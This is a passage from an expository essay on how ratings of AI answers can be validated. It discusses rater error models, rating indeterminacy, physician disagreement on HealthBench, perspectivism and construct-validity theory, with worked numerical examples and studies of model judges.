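$$t_1^2 = \frac{(t_1t_2)(t_1t_3)}{t_2t_3}$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $t_1^2$ is 0.64 and $t_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. Raters 1, 2 and 3 are therefore either 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, respectively, or 10%, 20% and 30% accurate.

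Researchers cannot tell from verdicts alone, however many they collect, whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two raters with independent errors agree on 68% of answers whether both are 80% accurate or both are 20% accurate. With any number of raters, reversing every hidden label and replacing each rater's accuracy with its complement, so that 80% becomes 20%, leaves the predicted verdicts exactly the same. Researchers therefore have to assume that the raters, taken together, do better than chance. This assumption is safe for physicians judging a well-known drug interaction, but less safe for lay raters reading a warm, confident reply that leaves out the interaction.

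The assumption of independent errors matters just as much. Suppose two physicians both overlook "GI" and agree with each other on every answer. They agree with a third rater on only 60% of answers, but that rater has tried each answer on patients and is always right about its clarity. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for the physicians and 60% for the third rater, when the true figures are 60% and 100%.

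The method therefore infers what it calls the true label from raters' responses. It finds the grouping of answers that best explains why the raters' verdicts correlate, without using the text of the answers or the wording of the criterion. If raters were asked about clarity but all responded to warmth, the inferred labels would sort the answers by warmth. Someone who thinks that raters' responses constitute quality might accept this, but would still have to explain why a rater who agrees with the others should get more weight.

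### One truth or one per rater

Before estimating the truth about an item, one could ask whether the raters were all trying to report the same thing. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way of finding out. They start with a shared truth and divide the errors into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone because "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. $\rho_i$ covers rater $i$'s stable tendencies, such as strictness or a lack of medical knowledge. $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise, which covers anything that varies with the occasion $t$, such as tiredness. Model judges don't get tired, but their scores also vary from run to run, and Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette*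 that this variation made the scores "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

The alternative is a model in which each rater has an individual truth about each item:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of item $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how rater $i$ interprets that item. Raters can still be wrong by their own standards. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss".

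They tried both models on VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose was whose, and marked which ones made sense.

This second round allows two definitions of error. Under the shared-truth model, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus label, while under the individual-truth model it is an error if the annotator who chose it later rejects it. The table shows how much the chance of an error varied, as a standard deviation in log-odds. An annotator 1.19 above the average on this scale has about 3.3 times the average odds of making an error.

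| What counts as an error | Variation between items | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Rejecting one's own label later | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. This is partly because Chew and colleagues used the annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. But the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were about a third lower on those items. Annotators seem to have read the ambiguous sentences in ways they were still willing to defend two months later, even though others had read them differently.

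In a further analysis of who accepted whose labels, annotators accepted about 90% of labels in a typical case. Some annotators were much stricter than others (standard deviation 1.08), and some items were harder to agree on (0.97). Acceptance also varied between pairs of annotators, though less (0.48), which means certain people tended to accept each other's labels more than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the dataset better than a shared one.

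The evidence for individual truths is mixed. By the criteria set beforehand, they should produce much more variation between pairs, and between the people who wrote the labels, than between items. But items varied twice as much as pairs, and who had written a label made almost no difference. The differences in strictness are large, but two people can agree on what follows from a sentence and still demand different amounts of care in an explanation. There were only four annotators, and in four of the 16 pairings someone judged their own labels, so part of the pairwise pattern may be people agreeing with themselves.

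Chew and colleagues call their diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation in labels, because annotators might accept each other's labels for other reasons. Two annotators might share a bad shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common, or they might have learned from the same examples. Experts might also side with experts and novices with novices, in which case one group could be wrong.

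The word "truth" is also misleading here, because the individual-truth model identifies only an opinion that someone still holds on a second look. It would therefore count no errors for the physicians who overlook "GI".

### When a rater would accept either verdict

Under both of these models, each item has one true rating for each rater. But a rater might think it reasonable to judge either that "can interact" states the risk of bleeding or that it doesn't. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a later version of their paper on gold labels. Many rating tasks conceal it because they use forced choice, which requires the rater to pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

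The earlier version sets out how response sets turn into forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship for each item as

$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

where:

- $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who would hold each response set if they worked carefully;
- $E$ gives the chance that a rater who would carefully choose one response set reports another by mistake;
- $F$ gives the chance that a rater with a certain response set picks each option when forced to choose;
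- $O$ gives the share of raters who end up picking each option.

The equation assumes that raters who share a careful response set have the same chance of each mistake, and that raters who report the same response set are as likely as each other to pick any given option from it. Raters may break the second assumption, for example if cautious physicians always fail doubtful answers and relaxed ones pass them.

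Suppose that no one makes mistakes, that 40% of raters accept only "yes", and that 60% accept both "yes" and "no". If the undecided raters choose "yes" with probability $p$, the share of "yes" verdicts is

$$0.4 + 0.6p$$

If every rater accepts "yes" and 40% of them reject "no", the other 60% accept both answers. When those 60% have to choose one and pick "yes" half the time, "yes" gets 70% of the verdicts. If they pick it one time in ten, it gets 46%. A majority vote would make the gold label "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, although the raters' opinions about the answer are identical. The "no" label is particularly odd because "yes" is the only answer every rater accepts.

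A few mistakes can change the label again. Suppose one in ten of the undecided raters overlooks the case for "no" and reports only "yes". Then 46% of raters report "yes" alone and 54% report both. If those 54% still pick "yes" one time in ten, "yes" gets 51.4% of the verdicts and the gold label goes back to "yes".

A convention for doubtful cases fixes $p$ in advance. On a yes-or-no criterion, Agent-ValueBench's rule about the lower defensible score would set $p$ to zero.

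Researchers can't tell from forced choices alone which ratings each rater would accept. A 70% share for "yes" could come from the undecided raters in the example, or from a panel in which 70% accept only "yes" and 30% accept only "no". Raters actually disagree only in the second case. To distinguish the two, researchers need response sets from at least some of the raters. For a yes-or-no criterion, a "maybe" option provides the same information if raters must use it whenever both verdicts seem reasonable.

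This affects which model judge a developer chooses. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are plainly clear, 20 are plainly unclear and 30 could reasonably be rated either way. The human raters usually fail those 30, so the gold label for each is "unclear". Judge A also fails them but gets ten of the plain cases wrong. Judge B gets every plain case right but passes the 30 doubtful ones. A matches 90% of the gold labels and B only 70%, so the standard check selects A, even though ten of A's verdicts are unreasonable and none of B's are.

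In experiments on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than the ones their own method selected using response sets. That figure is the largest gap they found, not a typical one. Still, it shows that high agreement with gold labels can be a bad reason to choose a judge, even if the human raters were careful.

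Response sets remain records of what raters think, though, so they can't expose a misconception that the whole panel shares.

### Why physicians disagree about HealthBench answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives some idea of how these sources of disagreement compare in medical ratings. It analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

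A statistical model divided the variation in the physicians' verdicts into three parts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because responses meet some criteria more often than others. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, which means few physicians can have been much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The remaining 81.8% is residual variation that neither factor explains.

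The residual includes ordinary differences between the responses as well as disagreement about particular cases, though Borgohain and Mariathas largely treat it as disagreement. Suppose physicians always agreed, and half the responses met each criterion. Neither the criterion nor the physician would explain any of the variation, so the residual would be 100% even though the physicians never disagreed.

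The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which implies an average variance of about 0.11 within a case, out of a total of 0.18. Differences between cases account for the remaining 0.07, and the criteria explain about 0.03 of that. The other 0.04, roughly a quarter of the variance that the criteria don't explain, comes from some responses meeting a criterion that others don't.

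The remaining residual still mixes two sources of disagreement. Two physicians may have settled but different views of a particular response, or one of them may have given a verdict that would have been different the next day. The data cannot separate these because no physician graded the same case twice, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. The day-to-day variation could be large. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

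They also modelled the disagreements directly, which avoids the problem of differences between responses. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so a few badly worded criteria can't be responsible for most of it. Medical specialty also explained very little. A predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

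One comparison did find a clear difference. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, as when a patient asks about "my blood thinner" without naming it. Irreducible uncertainty comes from medical questions that have no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
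|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect. This makes sense because the physicians were grading responses, not settling the medical question. If experts don't know whether a treatment works, two physicians can easily agree that a response should say so. But they may disagree if nobody knows which drug the patient takes, because each may assume a different one when judging the response.

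Borgohain and Mariathas infer that fuller conversations would reduce disagreement. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria involved. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases where the criterion was about seeking context and 19.2% where it was about hedging, so some of the effect could arise because conversations with missing details were rated on harder criteria. A better test would be to add the missing details to a random half of the conversations. The categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so even if the inference is correct, most of the disagreement has some other source.

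### Correct for one rater and not for another

Some researchers advocate perspectivism, the view that a dataset should preserve differences between raters, whatever their source, and not reduce them to one gold label. This is hard to fault as advice about data, because anyone can still calculate a majority from the individual labels, which can't be recovered if the dataset records only the majority.

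This advice doesn't imply that the dissenting labels are correct. A hospital might keep a radiologist's minority opinion because it could turn out to be right, or because it shows that the radiologist needs more training. Perspectivists often want to make the stronger claim that several labels can be right at once. They then need to explain how the same verdict can be correct for one rater and incorrect for another.

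In *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, Kölbel (2020) argues that whether concepts like "funny" and "beautiful" are correctly applied depends on who applies them. A person is correct to call a joke funny if and only if that person is disposed to be amused by it in favourable conditions. Kölbel calls such concepts judge-dependent. He compares them to thoughts whose correctness depends on who has them and when. It is correct to think that today is Tuesday only on Tuesdays, and only David Hume could correctly think that he was David Hume.

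Judge-dependence does not always lead to different verdicts. Kölbel suggests that "red" is judge-dependent too, but that part of the concept is that competent people in good conditions apply it to roughly the same things. Colour is then both judge-dependent and objective. People's responses to beauty vary a great deal, but Kölbel doesn't think this shows that some people are incompetent or looking in bad light.

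For criterion (d), this removes the contradiction in Wright's equation when two well-placed raters disagree about the blunt warning and the detailed one, because each verdict is correct only for the rater who gives it. A rater can still be wrong, for example by skimming an answer they would have liked if they had read it properly.

The view is plausible only for some criteria, and Kölbel's own evidence suggests a test for identifying them. He points out that people who call things beautiful when those things give them no pleasure, even in good conditions, seem not to have grasped the concept. "Pleasant to read" passes this test, because someone who finds a text tedious and sincerely calls it pleasant to read, without meaning that other people would enjoy it, is misusing the phrase. "Clear to a lay reader" fails, since a physician can find an answer clear and correctly say that a patient wouldn't.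 Criterion (b) also fails, because the rater's response has no bearing on whether the answer is right about bleeding.

"Better" also doesn't seem to mean "more liked by the rater." A rater can say "I like the chatty one more, but the other is the better answer" without any sign of confusion. A defender of this definition could reply that the relevant response is considered approval, not liking. That fits the rater's remark, but considered approval looks very much like the judgment that the answer is better, so the definition no longer explains that judgment in terms of anything else.

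Another objection is that relative truth makes it hard to see what raters are arguing about. If the blunt answer is better for one rater and the detailed answer is better for the other, each should be able to agree that the other has judged correctly. Yet raters who discuss a disputed item give reasons and sometimes change their minds, which would be strange if they were only reporting on themselves. Perhaps they are negotiating over which answer the developer should send, since patients will get only one. Their argument then makes sense, but it is about a joint decision, which they can't settle by agreeing that each verdict is correct for its own rater.

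Someone on warfarin who asks for the better answer doesn't want the one that is better for a rater in another country. If "better" is relative to a judge, the judge who matters is presumably the patient, and a panel's verdicts are useful only as predictions of what similar patients would conclude. Relative truth therefore gives raters less authority than it first appears to, because although it prevents them from overruling one another, it doesn't oblige the user to accept any of their verdicts.

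Perspectivists also have to decide which dissenting labels express a perspective. A rater who clicks at random often disagrees with others but has no perspective to preserve. Perspectivists can easily exclude such a rater by checking for consistency, but a rater who consistently prefers answers that agree with the user is harder to classify. To exclude this rater's labels as biased, they need a standard that the rater fails to meet. Without one, they would have to keep the labels as a perspective, and the training data would reward flattery.

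### What a split verdict can show

Disagreement alone doesn't show that an answer has no correct rating. Suppose 70% of a panel pass an answer on criterion (c) and 30% fail it. At least three situations would produce this split, and researchers can distinguish them by asking the same raters again or letting them choose more than one verdict.

| Situation | Raters who repeat their verdict when asked again | Raters who accept both verdicts |
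|---|---|---|
| The answer is clear, and every rater has a 30% chance of a slip | 58% | None, once they work carefully |
| 70% firmly think it is clear, and 30% firmly think it isn't | 100% | None |
| 40% accept only a pass, and 60% accept either and toss a coin | 70% | 60% |

These figures assume that raters don't remember their earlier ratings. They also show why a split verdict alone supports few conclusions, since the same 70% could come from raters making mistakes when there is one correct answer, from real disagreement, or from a panel in which no one would object to a pass.

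The 30% may have a different but legitimate idea of how much a lay reader should have to work out, or they may have mistaken beliefs about what patients know. The firmness of the division doesn't show which, because people repeat mistaken beliefs as reliably as true ones. Telling these raters how patients actually understood the answer would help to separate the two explanations. Raters who then change their verdict were relying on a factual belief, while those who keep it probably have a different standard.

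Raters may accept two conflicting verdicts as reasonable even when only one is correct. Suppose a patient writes only that they take "a blood thinner", and the answer tells them to mention any new painkiller at their next INR test, a regular blood test for people on warfarin. One physician assumes that the drug is warfarin and marks the advice as suitable. Another assumes that it is apixaban, a newer drug that doesn't require the test, and marks the advice as unsuitable. Both verdicts are reasonable given what the physicians know, but the patient is taking one drug or the other, so checking the packet would show that one verdict was wrong.

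## What construct validity can establish about ratings

Reading the packet shows which drug a patient takes, but there is no comparable way to check whether an answer is helpful. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with tests of anxiety and intelligence, because they could not measure these properties directly to check the tests against them. They called anxiety a construct, meaning a property that the scores are supposed to measure but that is distinct from the scores. They used the term construct validity for how well all the available evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of the construct.

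### From a word to a score

Before asking whether a score measures clarity, one has to say what "clarity" means. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, a set of questions for people who use model judges, rely on a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything people mean by a word. "Clear" can mean easy to read, well organised, unambiguous or easy to act on.
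- The systematized concept is the one meaning a researcher settles on and defines, such as "after one reading, an adult without medical training can tell what to do and why".
- Indicators are procedures for scoring answers, such as a comprehension test, a physician's rating out of five or a model judge's yes or no.
- Scores are the results for particular answers.

Adcock and Collier limit measurement to the steps from the systematized concept to the scores, and consider it valid if one can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of that concept. Getting from the background concept to the systematized one requires a choice. Raters can therefore affect a result in two ways, by helping to choose the definition and by producing the scores. If no one writes a definition, each rater has to supply one, and a researcher can't tell whether a rater misapplied the concept or had a different one in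 mind.

Researchers often don't define the concept they ask a model to measure. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, and found 27 papers with 50 such tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers referred to the concept only by a word or short phrase. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without explaining what counted as offensive. Human annotators who trained together may at least share an understanding of the word, but no one can trace a model's understanding to any particular group or tradition.

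### If the score defines the construct

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, called operationalism, one could define helpfulness as the average score that ten particular raters give with a particular rubric. Asking whether helpfulness is independent of the raters' responses then makes no sense, because those responses define it. But as with any view that equates quality with raters' judgments, the only detectable errors are mistakes in carrying out the procedure. Beyond those, a critic can object only that the word "helpful" will mislead people who see the scores.

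Bridgman also held that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. Suppose one panel gives the ibuprofen answer 4 out of 5 and a second panel gives it 2. A strict operationalist would say that each panel has measured something different, so they don't disagree. The same would apply to two versions of a model judge.

Researchers don't usually treat ratings as the definition of the trait being rated, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their hypothetical example, psychologists compare patients' dot-counting in a drawing with a psychiatrist's ratings to find out whether patients who count the dots are compulsively rigid. A report on such a study would normally describe the psychiatrist's qualifications and contact with the patients, which would be irrelevant if the psychiatrist's ratings defined rigidity.

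In the example, the psychiatrist rated one patient as rigid even though the patient didn't count dots. The psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the psychiatrist's rating should have no special authority over the tests unless someone has shown that it is a better measure. Studies of model judges often report that the human raters were physicians and then use their verdicts as gold labels, but the physicians' qualifications matter because their verdicts could be wrong.

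### Meaning from a network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other things. These laws can be rough or statistical, and some can connect one construct to another, but at least some must involve observable things.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine some further results. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims,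 whereas a test of ambition probably would correlate with them. None of these results is decisive, but only anxiety fits all of them.

A network for clarity might include these predictions:

- Patients who read answers with high clarity ratings phone the clinic less often to ask what the advice meant.
- The difference between clear and unclear answers is greatest for patients who struggle with reading.
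- Clarity ratings have little to do with whether the medical advice is correct.

All three connect the ratings to something other than ratings. The network view therefore requires part of a construct's meaning to be independent of raters' responses, since otherwise there would be nothing to test. But it doesn't require a complete definition in advance, because the relations researchers discover help define the construct.

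Temperature shows how far a measure can move from the human responses it was first based on. The concept began with some things feeling hotter than others, so human responses were the first standard. Then people found that a column of mercury usually expanded when things felt hotter, that observers agreed about its height, and that it gave more regular results than touch. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why the mercury expanded. Touch became a minor and fallible guide to temperature, although people had first trusted the thermometer because its readings matched touch.

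Early intelligence tests also gained credibility by agreeing with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for whatever had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's work. A measure can therefore be accepted at first because it agrees with raters and later be used to correct them. Comprehension tests might be used this way to correct ratings of clarity. It is harder to see what could correct ratings of helpfulness, which has no relations nearly as regular as those between heat, melting and pressure.

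The same flexibility can protect a bad measure. Suppose physicians rate some answers as clear, but patients understand those answers no better than the rest. The ratings may not measure clarity, the study may have been poor, or the prediction that patients understand clear answers better may have been wrong. A researcher could instead decide that "clarity" means elegance of expression, which need not help anyone understand. Cronbach and Meehl allow such a change but insist that it redefines the construct, so the new interpretation needs new data. Without that rule, the ratings could keep the label "clarity" whatever the results. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

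One of the checks that Cronbach and Meehl describe applies to models trained on rubric scores. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test may still be a good measure of ability if their schoolwork also improves, but not if only the scores rise. Similarly, if training raises a model's rubric score for clarity but patients understand its answers no better, the rubric is a poor measure of clarity, at least for models trained on it.

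### Two qualities and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of construct validation into a table that anyone can check. They argue that every score reflects both the quality being measured and the method of measuring it, so separating the two requires at least two qualities and two methods. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between measures of different qualities, even when they share a method.

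In their account, reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two physicians who use the same rubric is near the reliability end, while agreement between a physician's rating and a patient's result on a comprehension test is much closer to the validity end.

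Ratings often fail on discriminant evidence. In data that Campbell and Fiske took from a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with the test of courtesy. The test was unreliable (0.28, compared with 0.82 for the ratings), but a correlation of up to about 0.48 was still possible. The children may mostly have been recording whom they liked.

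Suppose researchers collect 200 answers to patients' questions about medicines, and raters score each one for helpfulness and clarity. Patients who haven't seen the ratings then read the answers and take two tests. In the comprehension test they explain the advice, and in the task-success test they act on it, for example by choosing a safe painkiller from a shelf. The table gives two imaginary sets of correlations across the answers.

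| Pair of measures | Supports the labels | Suggests that ratings follow length |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness and task success | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Rated clarity and comprehension | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Rated helpfulness and rated clarity | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Task success and comprehension | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Rated helpfulness and comprehension | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Rated clarity and task success | 0.25 | 0.08 |
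| Rated helpfulness and length | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Rated clarity and length | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Either test and length | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the column that supports the labels, each rating agrees best with the test of the same quality. Rated helpfulness correlates at 0.60 with task success but at 0.25 with comprehension, and rated clarity shows the reverse pattern. Each rating also agrees more with its own test than with the other rating, so a general impression of the answer can't explain most of the scores. Some correlation between the two ratings, here 0.40, is to be expected because people act on advice more successfully when they understand it. Campbell and Fiske would also check that the qualities are related in the same pattern under each method, but this requires at least three qualities.

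In the other column, the ratings correlate strongly with each other and barely with the tests. Clarity ratings predict comprehension no better than helpfulness ratings do. The length of the answers would explain this pattern. If two measures have only length in common, and all the relationships are linear, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with length. For the two ratings that is 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72, and for rated clarity and comprehension it is 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.08. Researchers who had collected only the ratings might have mistaken this effect of length for evidence that helpful answers tend to be clear.

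If we define clarity so that length has nothing to do with it, we can also quantify the problem. The square of 0.80 is 0.64, so at least 64% of the variation in the clarity ratings is irrelevant to clarity. Cronbach and Meehl do a similar calculation for a test of creativity that correlates with knowledge of arithmetic. But the figure depends on the definition, and someone who thinks a full explanation is part of being clear would reject it.

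These correlations wouldn't prove that length caused the ratings, because longer answers may also have more headings or reassuring phrases. Giving raters the same content at two lengths would test this more directly. The correlations also wouldn't prove that the raters were wrong. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither method measures the quality, only one does, or there is no single quality to measure. "Helpful" might cover both practical advice that works and emotional comfort, and the task-success test would miss the comfort.

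*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) provides a real example of the part of the table that uses only one method. It scored 210 pieces of work on five criteria meant to capture distinct qualities. Every pair of criteria correlated at 0.45 or more, and the paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying factors. Work that is good in one respect may tend to be good in others, or a general impression may affect every score. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the same qualities by a different method.

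### How different the methods are

Ratings can be almost perfectly consistent yet barely converge with other measures of the same construct. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation from respondents who had also completed a survey. A language model, Qwen3.5, scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability, meaning people's ability to get an explanation of what a system does. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996.

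The model's scores correlated with the authors' own survey answers at 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. Discriminant evidence was also weak, since the model's rights score correlated with the survey item on explainability (0.162) almost as strongly as with the item on rights. Five runs of one model with one prompt are about as similar as methods can be, so their agreement is evidence only of reliability.

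The correlations could be low even if the model read the texts correctly, because its task was to judge whether a text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were about those risks. A trade association might write at length about safety because regulators expect it to. Compared with other authors, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less. The two measures shared a label but captured different systematized concepts. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore treat the texts as evidence of what organisations say in public, and note that survey answers can be distorted as well. Researchers could check whether the model scored the texts correctly by having people read the same texts and answer the question in its prompt.

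Rating projects can make the same mistake. A score sheet could use the label "communicates risk" for both "Does the answer mention the risk of bleeding?" and "Does the patient finish reading it aware of the risk?" An answer that mentions the risk in the middle of a long paragraph may pass the first question and fail the second.

Convergent evidence is by far the most common kind in the review by Desai and colleagues. In 39 of the 50 tasks, researchers compared the model's scores with other measurements of the same concept, usually human labels. They reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind for 28 of the other 42. Some comparisons used very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Human labeling is also a fairly similar method to the model's scoring if the annotators read the same texts with the same instructions, because misleading features of the texts may influence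 both.

Desai and colleagues imagine a model that scores how unsafe people feel in their neighbourhood, based on what they write about it. As a simple discriminant check, researchers could give it comments that criticise the neighbourhood for other reasons, such as boredom or litter. If the model scores those as expressing fear, it is probably detecting general unhappiness. Agreement with human labels might not reveal this, because unhappy comments often mention safety.

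Convergent evidence is weaker still when it comes from a second set of models. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a rubric for emotional support and had a Claude model apply it to conversations. They then asked four other models, which had not seen the rubric, to score 50 of the conversations for empathy from 1 to 10. The average of these scores correlated at 0.748 with the average rubric score. They argue that the rubric must therefore capture more than the original judge's taste in style.

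The result makes it less likely that the scores reflect quirks of that one judge. But the judge and the four raters are all language models reading the same transcripts, and they may all give higher scores for warm phrases or long replies. One of the four came from the same company as the judge, and another gave valid scores for only 27 of the 50 conversations. The four raters also scored only one quality, so no one knows whether the correlation would have been just as high if they had scored fluency.

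Methods less similar to rubric scoring gave much lower figures. In 65 conversations between real people, the rubric score correlated at 0.17 with how empathetic the person seeking help found the supporter, and at 0.06 with how much that person's distress fell. These correlations may understate the rubric's validity, because most participants gave high ratings, which left little variation to predict. Still, the models' agreement is no reason to discount these correlations, because it came from a method more similar to rubric scoring and from different conversations.

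*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared the average rubric score from four judges with how often an analysis reached a verifiably correct result. The correlation was 0.361, with a plausible range of 0.074 to 0.573. Rubric scores still varied with the model that did the analysis after the researchers adjusted for the task and the verified result. The judges may have preferred some models' style, or recognised good reasoning that led to a wrong result. The paper recommends using rubric scores to supplement verification, not replace it.

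### Whether an attribute causes the scores

In 2004 Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. On this view, correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but no pattern of them makes it valid. A test that correlates with everything it is expected to may still measure something else. For example, thunder and lightning occur together, but a device that detects thunder doesn't measure lightning.

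This theory of validity depends more than any other on a construct distinct from raters' responses, because the attribute has to explain those responses. Criterion (b) can meet this requirement, since a careful rater passes an answer because it is correct about bleeding. But if being helpful were the same thing as getting high ratings, helpfulness couldn't cause the ratings. The ratings could then record helpfulness perfectly without measuring it, just as a vote count records who won an election but isn't caused by the victory.

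If clarity consists in patients' understanding, it can't cause the rating of a physician who reads the answer before any patient does. The answer's short sentences and familiar words cause both the physician's rating and the patients' understanding. If clarity is those features, as on an account like Pettit's, the rating can be a valid measurement of it. Otherwise the rating is a prediction of what patients will understand, which could still be accurate enough for most purposes. The comprehension test avoids this problem because patients' understanding causes their answers to its questions.

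"Better overall" may not refer to a single attribute. Researchers calculate socio-economic status from income, education and occupation, but it doesn't cause any of them. An overall verdict may likewise combine accuracy, clarity and tone, which raters may weight differently. Causal evidence could show which features influenced the verdict, but not whether the rater weighted them properly.

Statistical models sometimes assume the kind of common cause that Borsboom and colleagues require. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model in which an answer's hidden quality affects its chances of meeting the criteria in a rubric. The model's estimates of quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. We would expect roughly this result if a common attribute caused the verdicts, but the calculation doesn't identify the attribute. In the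 imaginary ratings that follow length, a hidden variable could completely explain the correlation between helpfulness and clarity, and a researcher might well name it "quality" even though it reflected length.

Under the causal definition, researchers still need evidence that the attribute exists and causes the scores. In practice, that evidence comes from experiments and from the kinds of relations Cronbach and Meehl describe, so the two theories differ more about what validity is than about how to investigate it.

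### Coherence without an answer key

Economists have a related problem when they ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner rivers. They can't compare the answers with a true value, but they can check whether the answers vary as economic theory predicts. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes using such checks on language models.

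Six models each received a published survey about water quality, in which people vote on policies that would improve rivers at the cost of an annual tax. Each model had to advise a household how to vote. Support should fall as the tax rises, a household should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one contained in it, and richer households should be willing to pay more.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, including those in which a household with an income of $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year for five years. In another round, Alexander and Kling asked it for the highest tax a richer household should accept, but its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. Yet at an income of $75,000, their valuations averaged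 about four and six times the human averages.

Alexander and Kling stress that passing these tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. A judge that scored answers purely by length would also be coherent, since it would always give the same answer the same score and would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To detect the problem, a researcher needs a prediction about what should and shouldn't affect helpfulness, and that prediction can't simply come from the judge's own scores. Economists can draw on a well-developed theory of demand, but there is no comparable theory of helpfulness.

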